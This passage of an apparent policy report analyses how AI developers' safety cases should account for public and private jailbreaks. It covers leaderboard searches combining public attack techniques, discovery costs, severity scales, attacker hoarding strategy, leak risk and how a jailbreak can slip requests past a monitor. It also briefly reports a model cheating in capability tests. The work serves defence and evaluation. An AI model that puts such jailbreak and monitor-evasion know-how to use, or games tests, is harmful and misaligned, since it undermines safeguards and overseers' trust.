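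Purchasing power is a less useful measure further up RAND's scale. A state can draw on legal cover, access to communications networks and infrastructure built up over decades, none of which has a market price. Prices can also make a state's attacks look more expensive than they are. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a certain browser attack costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That figure is a reasonable guide to who could buy the attack, but a state that already has the people and tools can carry out such an attack for much less and use the same capability many times.

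The best public attack is therefore only a minimum for what well-funded groups can do, since they may also have attacks of their own, but it is close to the maximum for people who can't find or commission one. A developer that wants to cover both could define poorer attackers by what they can get for a stated sum, and richer ones by their staff, time and access. The boundary between the two should be the point at which attackers can afford their own search for an attack, which depends on the model as well as the attacker. FAR.AI's leaderboard gave a minimum of about $14,000 for the strongest models, so an OC2 attacker with $10,000 would have to rely on attacks that others had published or put on sale. An OC1 hobbyist could pay for his own search if the model cost a hundredth as much to break.

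## How can the best public attack be identified and rated?

A developer that defines attackers by a budget of $10,000 needs to know what $10,000 buys. It has to find the attacks available to the people its claim covers, test them on its own model, and decide how much each one matters. It can start by collecting complete attacks from forums, papers and sellers. But copies of well-known attacks often fail on current models, so the developer also has to try attacks that people could assemble from public parts.

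### Testing combinations of public techniques

FAR.AI has done this on a large scale for its leaderboard, which applies the group's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a definition of the attacks that any frontier model should withstand. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the researchers catalogued more than 60 common techniques and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,500 of the hundreds of millions of valid combinations on each model. The software chose the parts of 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the parts of the other 500. Both sets covered 23 core techniques about evenly, so that the results wouldn't depend on just a few of them.

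The tests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats), with 72 harmful requests in each. Half of the requests are technical questions that outside experts reviewed, and the other half state a harmful aim openly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of those were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak for a domain if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests (54 or more).

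The counts and costs in this table come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI ran the tests in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. The last row comes from a separate test in which FAR.AI sent each request ten times without any jailbreak.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
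| Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Plain requests answered at least once, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the press release, FAR.AI writes that expert guidance "raised those counts to 385 and 231", which wrongly implies that these figures include the random finds. The totals with the random finds are 448 (63 + 385) and 249 (18 + 231).

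It is also easy to divide by the wrong number, because FAR.AI judged each attack separately in each of five domains. If each attack counts once, 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 and 77% of the expert's were universal in at least one domain. If each attack counts once per domain, the denominators are five times as large, and the rates fall to 1.3% and 15.4%. Either way, the expert found about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks per attack tried as the random search did on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

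Under the best-available-attack definition, the writer of a claim has to limit the skill attackers may use in adapting public attacks. FAR.AI's results show how much this limit matters. A claim about people who can only combine parts blindly could use the random results, while a claim about practised jailbreakers needs the expert's. The gap between these results could close quickly, because much of the expert's advantage lay in knowing which parts to use. The expert relied heavily on five parts that also raised success rates in the random tests, and left out others that made little difference or lowered them. If someone published a list of the best parts, beginners could copy it as easily as they copy a jailbreak. FAR.AI redacted operational details from its public report to avoid enabling misuse.

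The last row of the table shows why a developer can't test with plain requests instead of attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one plain request out of 360, but FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in Gemini and none in GPT-5.6 Sol. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that two systems may have similar scores on ordinary harmful requests but differ substantially in how easily people can bypass their safeguards.

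Because every model faced the same 1,500 attacks, the results also show that each system has its own public attack frontier. The developers had put their defences in different places. Anthropic's service rejected every plain request in all five domains before Claude Fable 5 could generate an answer. OpenAI's did so for most biology and cyber requests but for less than 3% of chemistry requests, so in chemistry GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals must have come mainly from the model itself. An attack that gets past one developer's defences may fail against the other's. F5 sells security products, and its *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports on another ranking that also put Claude Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

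A developer that uses FAR.AI's method for a safety case should report the strongest attack as well as the number of universal ones, because the safety claim depends on R, the highest share of harmful requests that any available attack fulfils. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so finding 448 instead of one changes how soon he is likely to succeed, and perhaps how hard the repair will be, but it doesn't raise R. The count can also miss dangerous attacks that fall below the 75% threshold. If the best attack on a model worked on 53 of the 72 requests, the count would be zero, but R would be about 74%.

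### What the prices mean

FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak in two ways. The simpler method divides what FAR.AI spent on a model and domain by the number of universal jailbreaks it found there. This makes a model look very cheap to break if many of those jailbreaks are near-copies.

The stricter method estimates what a sensible attacker would spend before finding his first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

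It corrects the middle term for near-copies. The attacker tries each attack on eight requests and pays for a test of about 100 only if at least half succeed. The larger test is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. By this estimate, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 in Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak in either model.

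The choice of method can reverse the order of the domains. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls cybersecurity Grok's weakest domain, at $24. The stricter estimate puts the cost at $206, the highest of the four domains with any finds, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea. FAR.AI also states in the announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5.

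The cost also depends on the attacker's method. An attacker who skips the quick screen and gives every attack the full test pays about 5 to 11 times as much. FAR.AI varied these and other settings and found that the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more reliable than any one price.

All these figures are discovery costs, which FAR.AI describes as a measure of how hard an attack is to find rather than a market price. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and someone without it would have to build his own. The figures still give a rough idea of what a seller could charge. Nobody with the right tools would pay $5,000 for a jailbreak he could find himself for $200, although a buyer without them might.

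The $14,200 for the two strongest models is a lower bound, not an observed price. FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much on average to find a jailbreak. The figure is the same for both models in all five domains because it is the highest bound that a search of this size can establish. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with $10,000 would still succeed about half the time. A developer therefore can't rule out attackers just because their budgets are below the average cost.

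### What a search that finds nothing can show

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal in any domain on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Let p be the share of all possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks for one domain. If the draws are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than that. The rule of three gives a shortcut for this calculation, with a 95% upper limit of about 3/n after n failures and no successes.

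An upper limit of 0.3% still allows for many working jailbreaks because the space of combinations is enormous. Even among 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000. The limit is also an average over the 23 core techniques. Each appeared in only about 43 random attacks, and 43 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 7% among attacks built on that technique. An attacker who happened to concentrate on a technique with a rate that high would need far fewer tries than the overall limit suggests.

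The expert's 500 failed attacks don't lower the limit to 0.2%, because they are not a random sample. They are still informative, probably more so than the random attacks, because the same 500 produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on the other two models. But they can't be turned into a percentage, and they reflect one person's idea of what tends to work.

A null result also depends on how accurate the graders are. FAR.AI used automated graders, which missed 23.6% of the real successes in a check against 600 human-labelled responses. If they missed the same share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a recorded 75%. In biology, where they missed a third, even an attack that always worked would usually score below 75%. The miss rate may vary between attacks, but a null result in biology is still weaker evidence than one in cybersecurity, where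 the graders missed only 11.4%. The graders also wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, a rate low enough that the hundreds of jailbreaks found in Grok and Gemini are unlikely to be mistakes.

FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum. A model that fails it can be broken with techniques that other developers already defend against, but passing shows only that the model withstood the attacks in the test. The largest omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the model's replies. FAR.AI notes that these can work well on the strongest models but left them out because each one needs its own expensive search. The 0.3% limit therefore doesn't apply to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the leaderboard tests had found none.

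This kind of search is most useful for a safety case when it succeeds, because one universal jailbreak made from public parts disproves a claim that attackers who can combine those parts won't get past the safeguards. A failed search supports the claim only for the combinations it sampled, and the developer still has to look for finished attacks that someone has posted or put on sale.

### Anthropic's severity scale

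Once the developer has a list of working attacks, it has to decide which ones matter. Many software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate how serious flaws in their programs are. In July 2026, after a disputed jailbreak had led to a brief suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it.

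The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to determine its level.

**Capability gain** is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than he could with the tools he already has. The top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. If the gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Unreliable answers lower the score.

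**Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works for. A jailbreak that works for only a single software vulnerability scores zero. Breadth matters most when an attacker has to complete several steps, since a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a running attack. Graders assume the attacker already has the recipe, so this axis rates what the earlier sections called execution cost. Skill here means skill with language models, and hacking expertise is rated under capability gain.

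**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it is effectively public, gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. The axis mainly measures how easily an attacker can acquire the technique from others, but it includes discovery because an attacker who can't copy a technique may be able to find it himself. The score therefore roughly reflects whichever takes less effort, acquiring the technique or discovering it, which is also what mattered in the effort model once attackers could share. The draft is less clear about a technique that is easy to find but known only to one researcher who keeps it confidential. It seems to qualify for both full marks and zero. Full marks is the cautious choice, since someone else may soon find it too.

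Graders may set the final level above the sum but not below it. They might raise it if a jailbreak exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

Adding the scores is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to repair first. A powerful one that only its finder knows about could leak, so it should rank high. But the writer of a safety case needs to know who can use the jailbreak, and the total doesn't show this. A very powerful secret jailbreak can get the same level as a modest public one, but only the public one belongs in a best-available-attack class. When a jailbreak becomes public, its score changes on just one of the four axes, but the number of people who can obtain it may go from one to everyone with an internet connection. The writer therefore needs the separate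 scores. Discoverability and ease of weaponization help to decide which attackers can use the jailbreak, and capability gain and breadth show what they could do with it.

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can, so the capability gain and the rating are both high. In the third case, someone does the same with a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model behaved the same way.

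The example makes sense if the jailbreak can only get the model to find Log4Shell. But a careful researcher may choose an old flaw because it's safe to demonstrate. The same technique might also get the model to find unknown flaws, which would be a large gain. Graders should therefore ask what else the jailbreak unlocks before they accept a score of zero.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

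In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

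It resembles Anthropic's draft closely. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic had shaped it, but Anthropic helped found the Forum, as did Google and Microsoft, which were among the partners on the earlier scale. The Forum has four scores from 0 to 3, and groups them into severity and likelihood:

| What graders score | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's 0 | The Forum's 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
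| Severity: what the attacker gains | Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Severity: how widely it works | Breadth | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Likelihood: how easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Needs continual steering by a highly knowledgeable person | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
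| Likelihood: how easy it is to get | Discoverability | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just for being easy to use. The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

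The lowest level of the Forum's discovery score describes what a person would need to find the technique. FAR.AI's cost estimates would be one way to quantify this, with Grok 4.5 near the easy end and the two strongest models much further away. Anthropic's draft treats secrecy more clearly, explicitly giving a zero to a hard technique that a trusted reporter keeps private.

The Forum's capability score defines a zero by comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, but defines a three by comparing it with the same model without safeguards. If a model is no better than existing tools even without safeguards, a perfect jailbreak of it would fit both descriptions. The ceiling suggests that the score should then be zero, and the final version would be clearer if it said so. The Forum's top score for scope also differs from what FAR.AI means by universal. A jailbreak that helps with two unrelated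 kinds of cyberattack, but with only a third of the requests in each, could get a three from the Forum without meeting FAR.AI's threshold for universal.

Neither scale measures how many different models a jailbreak works on, but *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, does. Its score out of 10 is ten times the weighted sum of the share of vendors affected (weight 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), the range of subjects (0.3) and the quality of the answers (0.3). In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gives answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. The formula has no term for availability, so posting the jailbreak online would not change its score.

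For a safety case about one system, whether an attack works on that system matters more than how many vendors' models it works on. But success across vendors helps a developer guess which public attacks to test first, since an attack that worked on several competitors' models is more likely to work on the developer's model too.

### Which attacks are public, and what people can do without the model

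Both severity scales measure capability gain against a baseline of existing tools, which changes over time. The best-available-attack definition also has a moving baseline, the attacks that people can find or buy. The two baselines are easy to confuse because both depend on what is publicly available, but they affect risk differently. A new public attack makes it easier to get past the model's safeguards, whereas a new public tool for the harmful task gives people less reason to try.

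In the uplift model that Clymer and colleagues use, public attacks change the risk with the protected model, while other tools change the risk that would exist without it. In the invented example from the section on effort, a novice needed 120 days for a harmful project without the model, 80 days with it if he had to find his own jailbreak, and 20.5 days with a published one. If someone released another tool that does the job in 30 days, the novice would use it unless he had a published jailbreak, because attackers always take the fastest route.

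| Time needed without the model | Is a jailbreak public? | Expected successes per year | Uplift from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | No | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 120 days | Yes | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 30 days | No | 0.74 | 0 |
| 30 days | Yes | 1.01 | 0.27 |

With a public jailbreak, the new tool cuts the model's uplift from 0.97 to 0.27, but the world is no safer, because about one project a year still succeeds. Without a public jailbreak, the tool reduces the model's uplift to zero but makes the world much more dangerous. So a severity rating can fall because the danger has spread elsewhere, even if the safeguards don't work. They fail just as badly in the last row as in the second, so a claim that attackers can't get past them would be false in both.

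A developer should state the two baselines separately in its safety case, each with its own date. It has to track public attacks if it claims that its safeguards hold, and if it claims that a jailbreak would add little, it has to track what else people could use and be able to show that those alternatives are as good. The Forum's example is an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Tom's Hardware explains that a jailbroken model adds little here because people can already buy such attacks on the black market, but that the rating could be higher if the model made the attack better than anything for sale.

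A single jailbreak can affect both baselines when there are several models. If someone posts an attack on Grok 4.5, the public attack frontier for Grok changes immediately. For Claude Fable 5, the same post may change only the other baseline, because attackers can now get from Grok some of what Fable's safeguards block. Anthropic already bases Fable 5's limits partly on what other models can do. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but is willing to let it help with those they can.

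This is sensible for a single developer, since blocking what everyone can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. It is more troubling if every developer reasons this way. Two companies with equally capable models and equally weak safeguards could each point to the other's model and conclude that a jailbreak of their own adds nothing. Both would be right about their own uplift, and the harm would remain possible until both fixed their safeguards. To avoid this, a developer could calculate capability gain twice, once against everything available and once leaving out other companies' models that attackers can use only by jailbreaking them. If the gain is zero only in the first calculation, the low rating depends on a competitor's weak safeguards and could change as soon as the competitor fixes them.

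## How should the argument treat attacks that are kept private?

A developer can rate only the attacks it knows about. If someone finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, it doesn't count towards the public attack frontier, however well it works. This is the most serious objection to the best-available-attack definition, because even a true claim about public attacks can be almost no evidence of what the best attackers can do.

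Participants in bounty programmes, like attackers, may keep jailbreaks private. The confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise can require them to keep quiet indefinitely, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A participant whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may therefore not be free to warn that company. Other developers often have no proper channel for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

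### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the AI Security Institute tested safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let GPT-5.6 Sol carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its capabilities. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and repair the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably referring to this work when they mention a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol without saying who found it.

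FAR.AI tested the same model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had made its repairs, and found no universal jailbreak using public techniques. It did not try adaptive attacks. The institute also had information that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its automated monitor and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The two results show that a failed search with public techniques is weak evidence of what a capable team can do, but given these differences, they don't prove that anyone had a working private attack after launch.

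The same thing happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreaks for it, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found one. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, that jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

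### When it pays to wait

The institute reports what it finds, but a criminal has no reason to. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that some attackers may be holding back their best jailbreaks. Using a jailbreak helps the developer discover and fix it, so an attacker may do better to save it for a later model that would be more useful to him.

The essay turns this into a small model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the time in which models' capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. If using it now is worth 1, then waiting Δ months is worth

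U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ).

A jailbreak with half-life h lasts h/ln 2 on average, so the attacker should wait for that average lifetime minus one doubling time, τ. The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, its figure for how quickly the length of task that AI systems can complete is doubling, based on measurements from the research group METR.

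| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 0 | About 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is below about three months, an attacker does better to use it at once than to hoard it. A developer could therefore discourage hoarding by changing its safeguards often enough to break attacks it has never seen, and attackers would have to reveal their methods sooner.

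The gain from waiting is small for a half-life of six months. The attacker gives up a guaranteed reward for a 60% chance of one twice as large, which many people would refuse. If he also values income 5% less for each month he waits, the best delay falls from 4.4 months to 1.7. The result is just as sensitive to τ. If capabilities doubled every 8.6 months instead of every 4.3, the attacker would again do best to act at once. The value of τ is also uncertain, as OpenAI reports that METR did not consider its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol robust because the model cheated so often in the tests.

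The assumption about value matters even more. If the value of a jailbreak doubled along with capabilities, instead of growing by a fixed amount, anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than τ should wait forever. If current models already give the attacker everything he needs, he gains nothing by waiting. The essay acknowledges that value could grow faster or slower than it assumes. For an attacker with a single goal, value may not grow smoothly, since the jailbreak is worthless until a model can do the job and gains little value after that.

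The model also treats use as all or nothing, but an attacker could use the jailbreak quietly today and again later. With a six-month half-life, this is better than waiting if the jailbreak has more than about an 18% chance of escaping notice during the early use. With a 12-month half-life, the chance has to be above about 47%. Even impatient attackers can keep their jailbreaks out of the public record, because they can use them without publishing them.

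Nobody knows how many attackers think this strategically. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but offers no direct evidence. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in specialist communities, and that their complexity stayed stable over time. It concludes that human ingenuity limits how far attacks can develop. These findings don't rule out stockpiling, because a simple attack can be a strong one and records of attempts can't include attacks that people are saving.

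The essay also argues that, even if nobody is hoarding jailbreaks, many people with the skills to build strong ones, such as experienced hackers, may not have tried because models are still too weak to be worth their time. A more capable model could attract them. Both hoarding and this lack of interest make a year with few attacks on an old model poor evidence about its successor, whose release the strongest attackers may be waiting for.

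### How long software exploits stay secret

Conventional hacking has better data on secret attacks. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that has no publicly released fix. Ablon and Bogart (2017, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*) obtained records of 207 such exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group of researchers. They counted an exploit as dead once someone else had made its flaw public.

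The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. This is fairly close to the constant decay that the jailbreak model assumes, although slightly more exploits ended early than constant decay would produce. If jailbreaks lasted as long, an attacker following the formula would wait about six and a half years.

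In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. The figure was only 0.87% in a typical 90 days, but 40% over the full 14 years. These rates don't include flaws that another group found and also kept secret, so the true rate of rediscovery must have been higher.

The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of these died after an average of only 1.4 years. Seven cases are too few to establish much, but the difference is what one would expect if attacks that change hands are harder to keep secret. Ablon and Bogart also heard from researchers who had bad experiences with brokers, including one broker who resold exploits to several buyers. So an attack first sold to one private buyer may not stay private for long.

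Exploits can also go unused for reasons other than strategy. One group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its finished exploits were unused because no customer had asked for them yet.

### Why jailbreaks may have different lifetimes

Jailbreaks of a centrally hosted model probably stop working sooner than these exploits did, partly because the developer can fix the model for every user at once. For conventional software, another RAND report gives an average interval between minor updates of 20 days for mobile phones and 178 days for industrial control systems.

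A hosted model's developer also handles every request, so it has a chance to notice an attack in use. Makers of conventional software usually don't see what happens on their customers' machines. None of the vulnerability researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use of an exploit had caused it to stop working, though they didn't know everything their customers did. They mostly blamed routine code changes, but in the group's own records, other people's discoveries had led to security patches for 69 flaws, while code revisions had removed only 21. Finally, a popular model may have far more attackers than an obscure program, so someone is more likely to find the same weakness again.

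But the knowledge behind a jailbreak may stay useful after the jailbreak is fixed. The AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks similar to the ones OpenAI had repaired. OpenAI also notes that its regular red-teamers build up techniques over time and don't start from scratch with each model. Criminals can presumably do the same. An attacker who can replace a jailbreak in a day loses very little when one is fixed, so for him, h should measure how long his methods last.

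When people run a model on their own computers, however, a jailbreak of it can work indefinitely, because they can keep the old copy. Similarly, thirteen of the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's records were "immortal", meaning they would never be repaired because the makers no longer maintained the software.

### A separate claim for attackers with private attacks

One remedy is to limit the main claim to public attacks and make a second claim about groups that can find their own attacks. For the second claim, the developer has to show that these groups would gain little from the model, that very few of them would try to misuse it, or that the developer would catch them before they did serious harm, since it can't argue that the safeguards will stop them. Classifying attackers by their resources helps with the first two arguments.

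OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks covers mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal operations that currently lack the skills or resources for the worst attacks. OpenAI argues that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model to get serious help, and that needing a new jailbreak for each one would make this exponentially harder. This is a good argument about narrow jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to universal ones, and the institute's jailbreaks did support long tasks.

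A claim that the developer would catch such attackers therefore needs its own test. The developer could give testers a working universal jailbreak, have them carry out a harmless stand-in for a complete attack, and record how far they get before its monitoring stops them. The monitor's score on separate examples is not enough. OpenAI's monitoring system catches 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. If its misses were independent, it would almost certainly catch someone who made 20 such requests, but a jailbreak that gets one request past the monitor may get all 20 past it.

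### Testing against attacks stronger than any public one

Developers can also add a safety margin by requiring safeguards to withstand attacks stronger than anything published or on sale. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 per hour, that is about $1 million, the entire budget RAND assigns to an OC3 criminal group for one operation.

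OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With blocking turned on, the jailbroken model solved 10% at first and none after OpenAI made repairs. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI repaired everything they found before launch.

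That final 0% applies only to an attack OpenAI already knew about. The institute's experts kept finding others within hours, so a margin that looks large when measured in computing time may be small against skilled people. The developer should therefore use several kinds of search and report the strongest result.

The institute's success is harder to interpret because its testers had inside information, and nobody knows how large an advantage that gave them. A developer could measure the advantage by having two equally skilled teams attack the same version, one with inside information and one without. The information provides a large margin if the second team takes 50 times as long, but a small one if it takes twice as long.

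The developer also needs evidence of how far private attackers are ahead of the public. It could record when its red team finds each attack and when an equivalent one becomes public. If the gap were usually eight months, the red team's best attack would be a reasonable estimate of what the public might have within that time. The most capable private groups may already have better attacks than the red team does.

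OpenAI doesn't claim that GPT-5.6 Sol withstands universal cyber jailbreaks. A strict version of this remedy would have ruled out that claim, because the institute found some in every round and expected more. OpenAI thinks any model likely has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and costly to find. The argument has to rely on the other barriers against attackers who find one anyway.

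### Estimating the chance of a leak

People who can't find their own jailbreak benefit from a private one only if it becomes available, either because someone leaks it or because someone else finds and shares it. A developer can estimate that risk directly. If K private attacks exist and each becomes public at a rate of λ per year, and these events are independent, the chance that at least one becomes public within t years is

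P = 1 − e^(−Kλt).

Ablon and Bogart's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7% gives a rough illustration. At that rate, the chance that at least one private attack is rediscovered within a year is 44% if there are ten and 95% if there are 50. The average exploit lifetime of 6.9 years, which they estimated from 127 of the exploits, implies a higher rate of about 13% a year, which would raise the chance for ten attacks to 77%. A safety case's claim that a leak is unlikely may therefore be wrong even if each private attack is unlikely to leak.

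A leak matters more the longer the attack keeps working afterward, which depends on how the developer responds. In the earlier invented example, novices succeeded 0.14 times a year without a public jailbreak and 1.01 times a year with one. Suppose ten private attacks exist, each becomes public at the 5.7% rate, and each works for 30 days after that. A jailbreak would be public for about 5% of the year, and the expected number of successes a year would rise from 0.14 to 0.18. The increase would be far larger if leaked attacks worked for a year.

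It is doubtful that private attacks leak independently, because one group may hold many of them. If a disgruntled member of a group with ten attacks posts them all, they become public on the same day, and fixing any one of them achieves little. Such a leak is less likely than at least one leak among ten separate owners, but it would do more damage. The developer should estimate its risk separately.

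The number of private attacks is the hardest input to estimate. A developer could have two red teams search separately and count how many jailbreaks both find, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one team finds 20 distinct jailbreaks, the other finds 15, and three appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to find the same things. Ablon and Bogart warn that a small overlap can mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find, so the developer should also record how long each discovery took.

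A developer can estimate the leak rate by checking how many of the jailbreaks in its confidential bounty reports later appear in public. This requires watching the sites that jailbreakers use. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that Open Measures, a threat-intelligence company, found jailbreakers on many sites, but mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. Private channels are harder to watch, so the measured rate will be too low.

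A single developer may see too few leaks to estimate a leak rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would take reports from outside researchers, pass them to every affected developer, and publish figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. If the clearing house also recorded when each reported jailbreak first appeared in public, developers could use rates measured on jailbreaks instead of borrowing them from software exploits. Until someone collects such data, a developer should calculate its risk at several leak rates and claim only what holds at the highest plausible rate.

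## How can a safety argument stay valid as public attacks improve?

Private attacks can leak at any time, and people keep finding and publishing new ones. A developer that has tested its model against current public attacks therefore has to decide what to promise about future ones.

Suppose again that the developer's limit for a public attack is 70% of a fixed set of chemistry requests. It can build three different claims on that limit:

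| Form | What the developer claims | What would make it false | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | On 1 March, no public attack exceeded 70% | A mistake in the tests | Test results |
| Rolling | No public attack exceeds 70%, whatever the date | Any new attack that does | A forecast of what strangers will invent |
| Maintained | No public attack exceeded 70% on 1 March, and if a later one does, the developer will restore the limit within ten days | A missed deadline, or a mistake in the tests | Test results, and proof that the developer can notice and respond in time |

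A dated claim covers the attacks that were public on a fixed date, such as 1 March. If it was true then, it stays true, because that set of attacks cannot grow. But it gradually becomes less relevant as attackers adopt newer attacks. A minister or a customer wants to know whether the model withstands the attacks that are public now, which is a rolling claim. A new attack can make a rolling claim false overnight with no change to the model, and the developer may keep repeating the claim for weeks before finding out.

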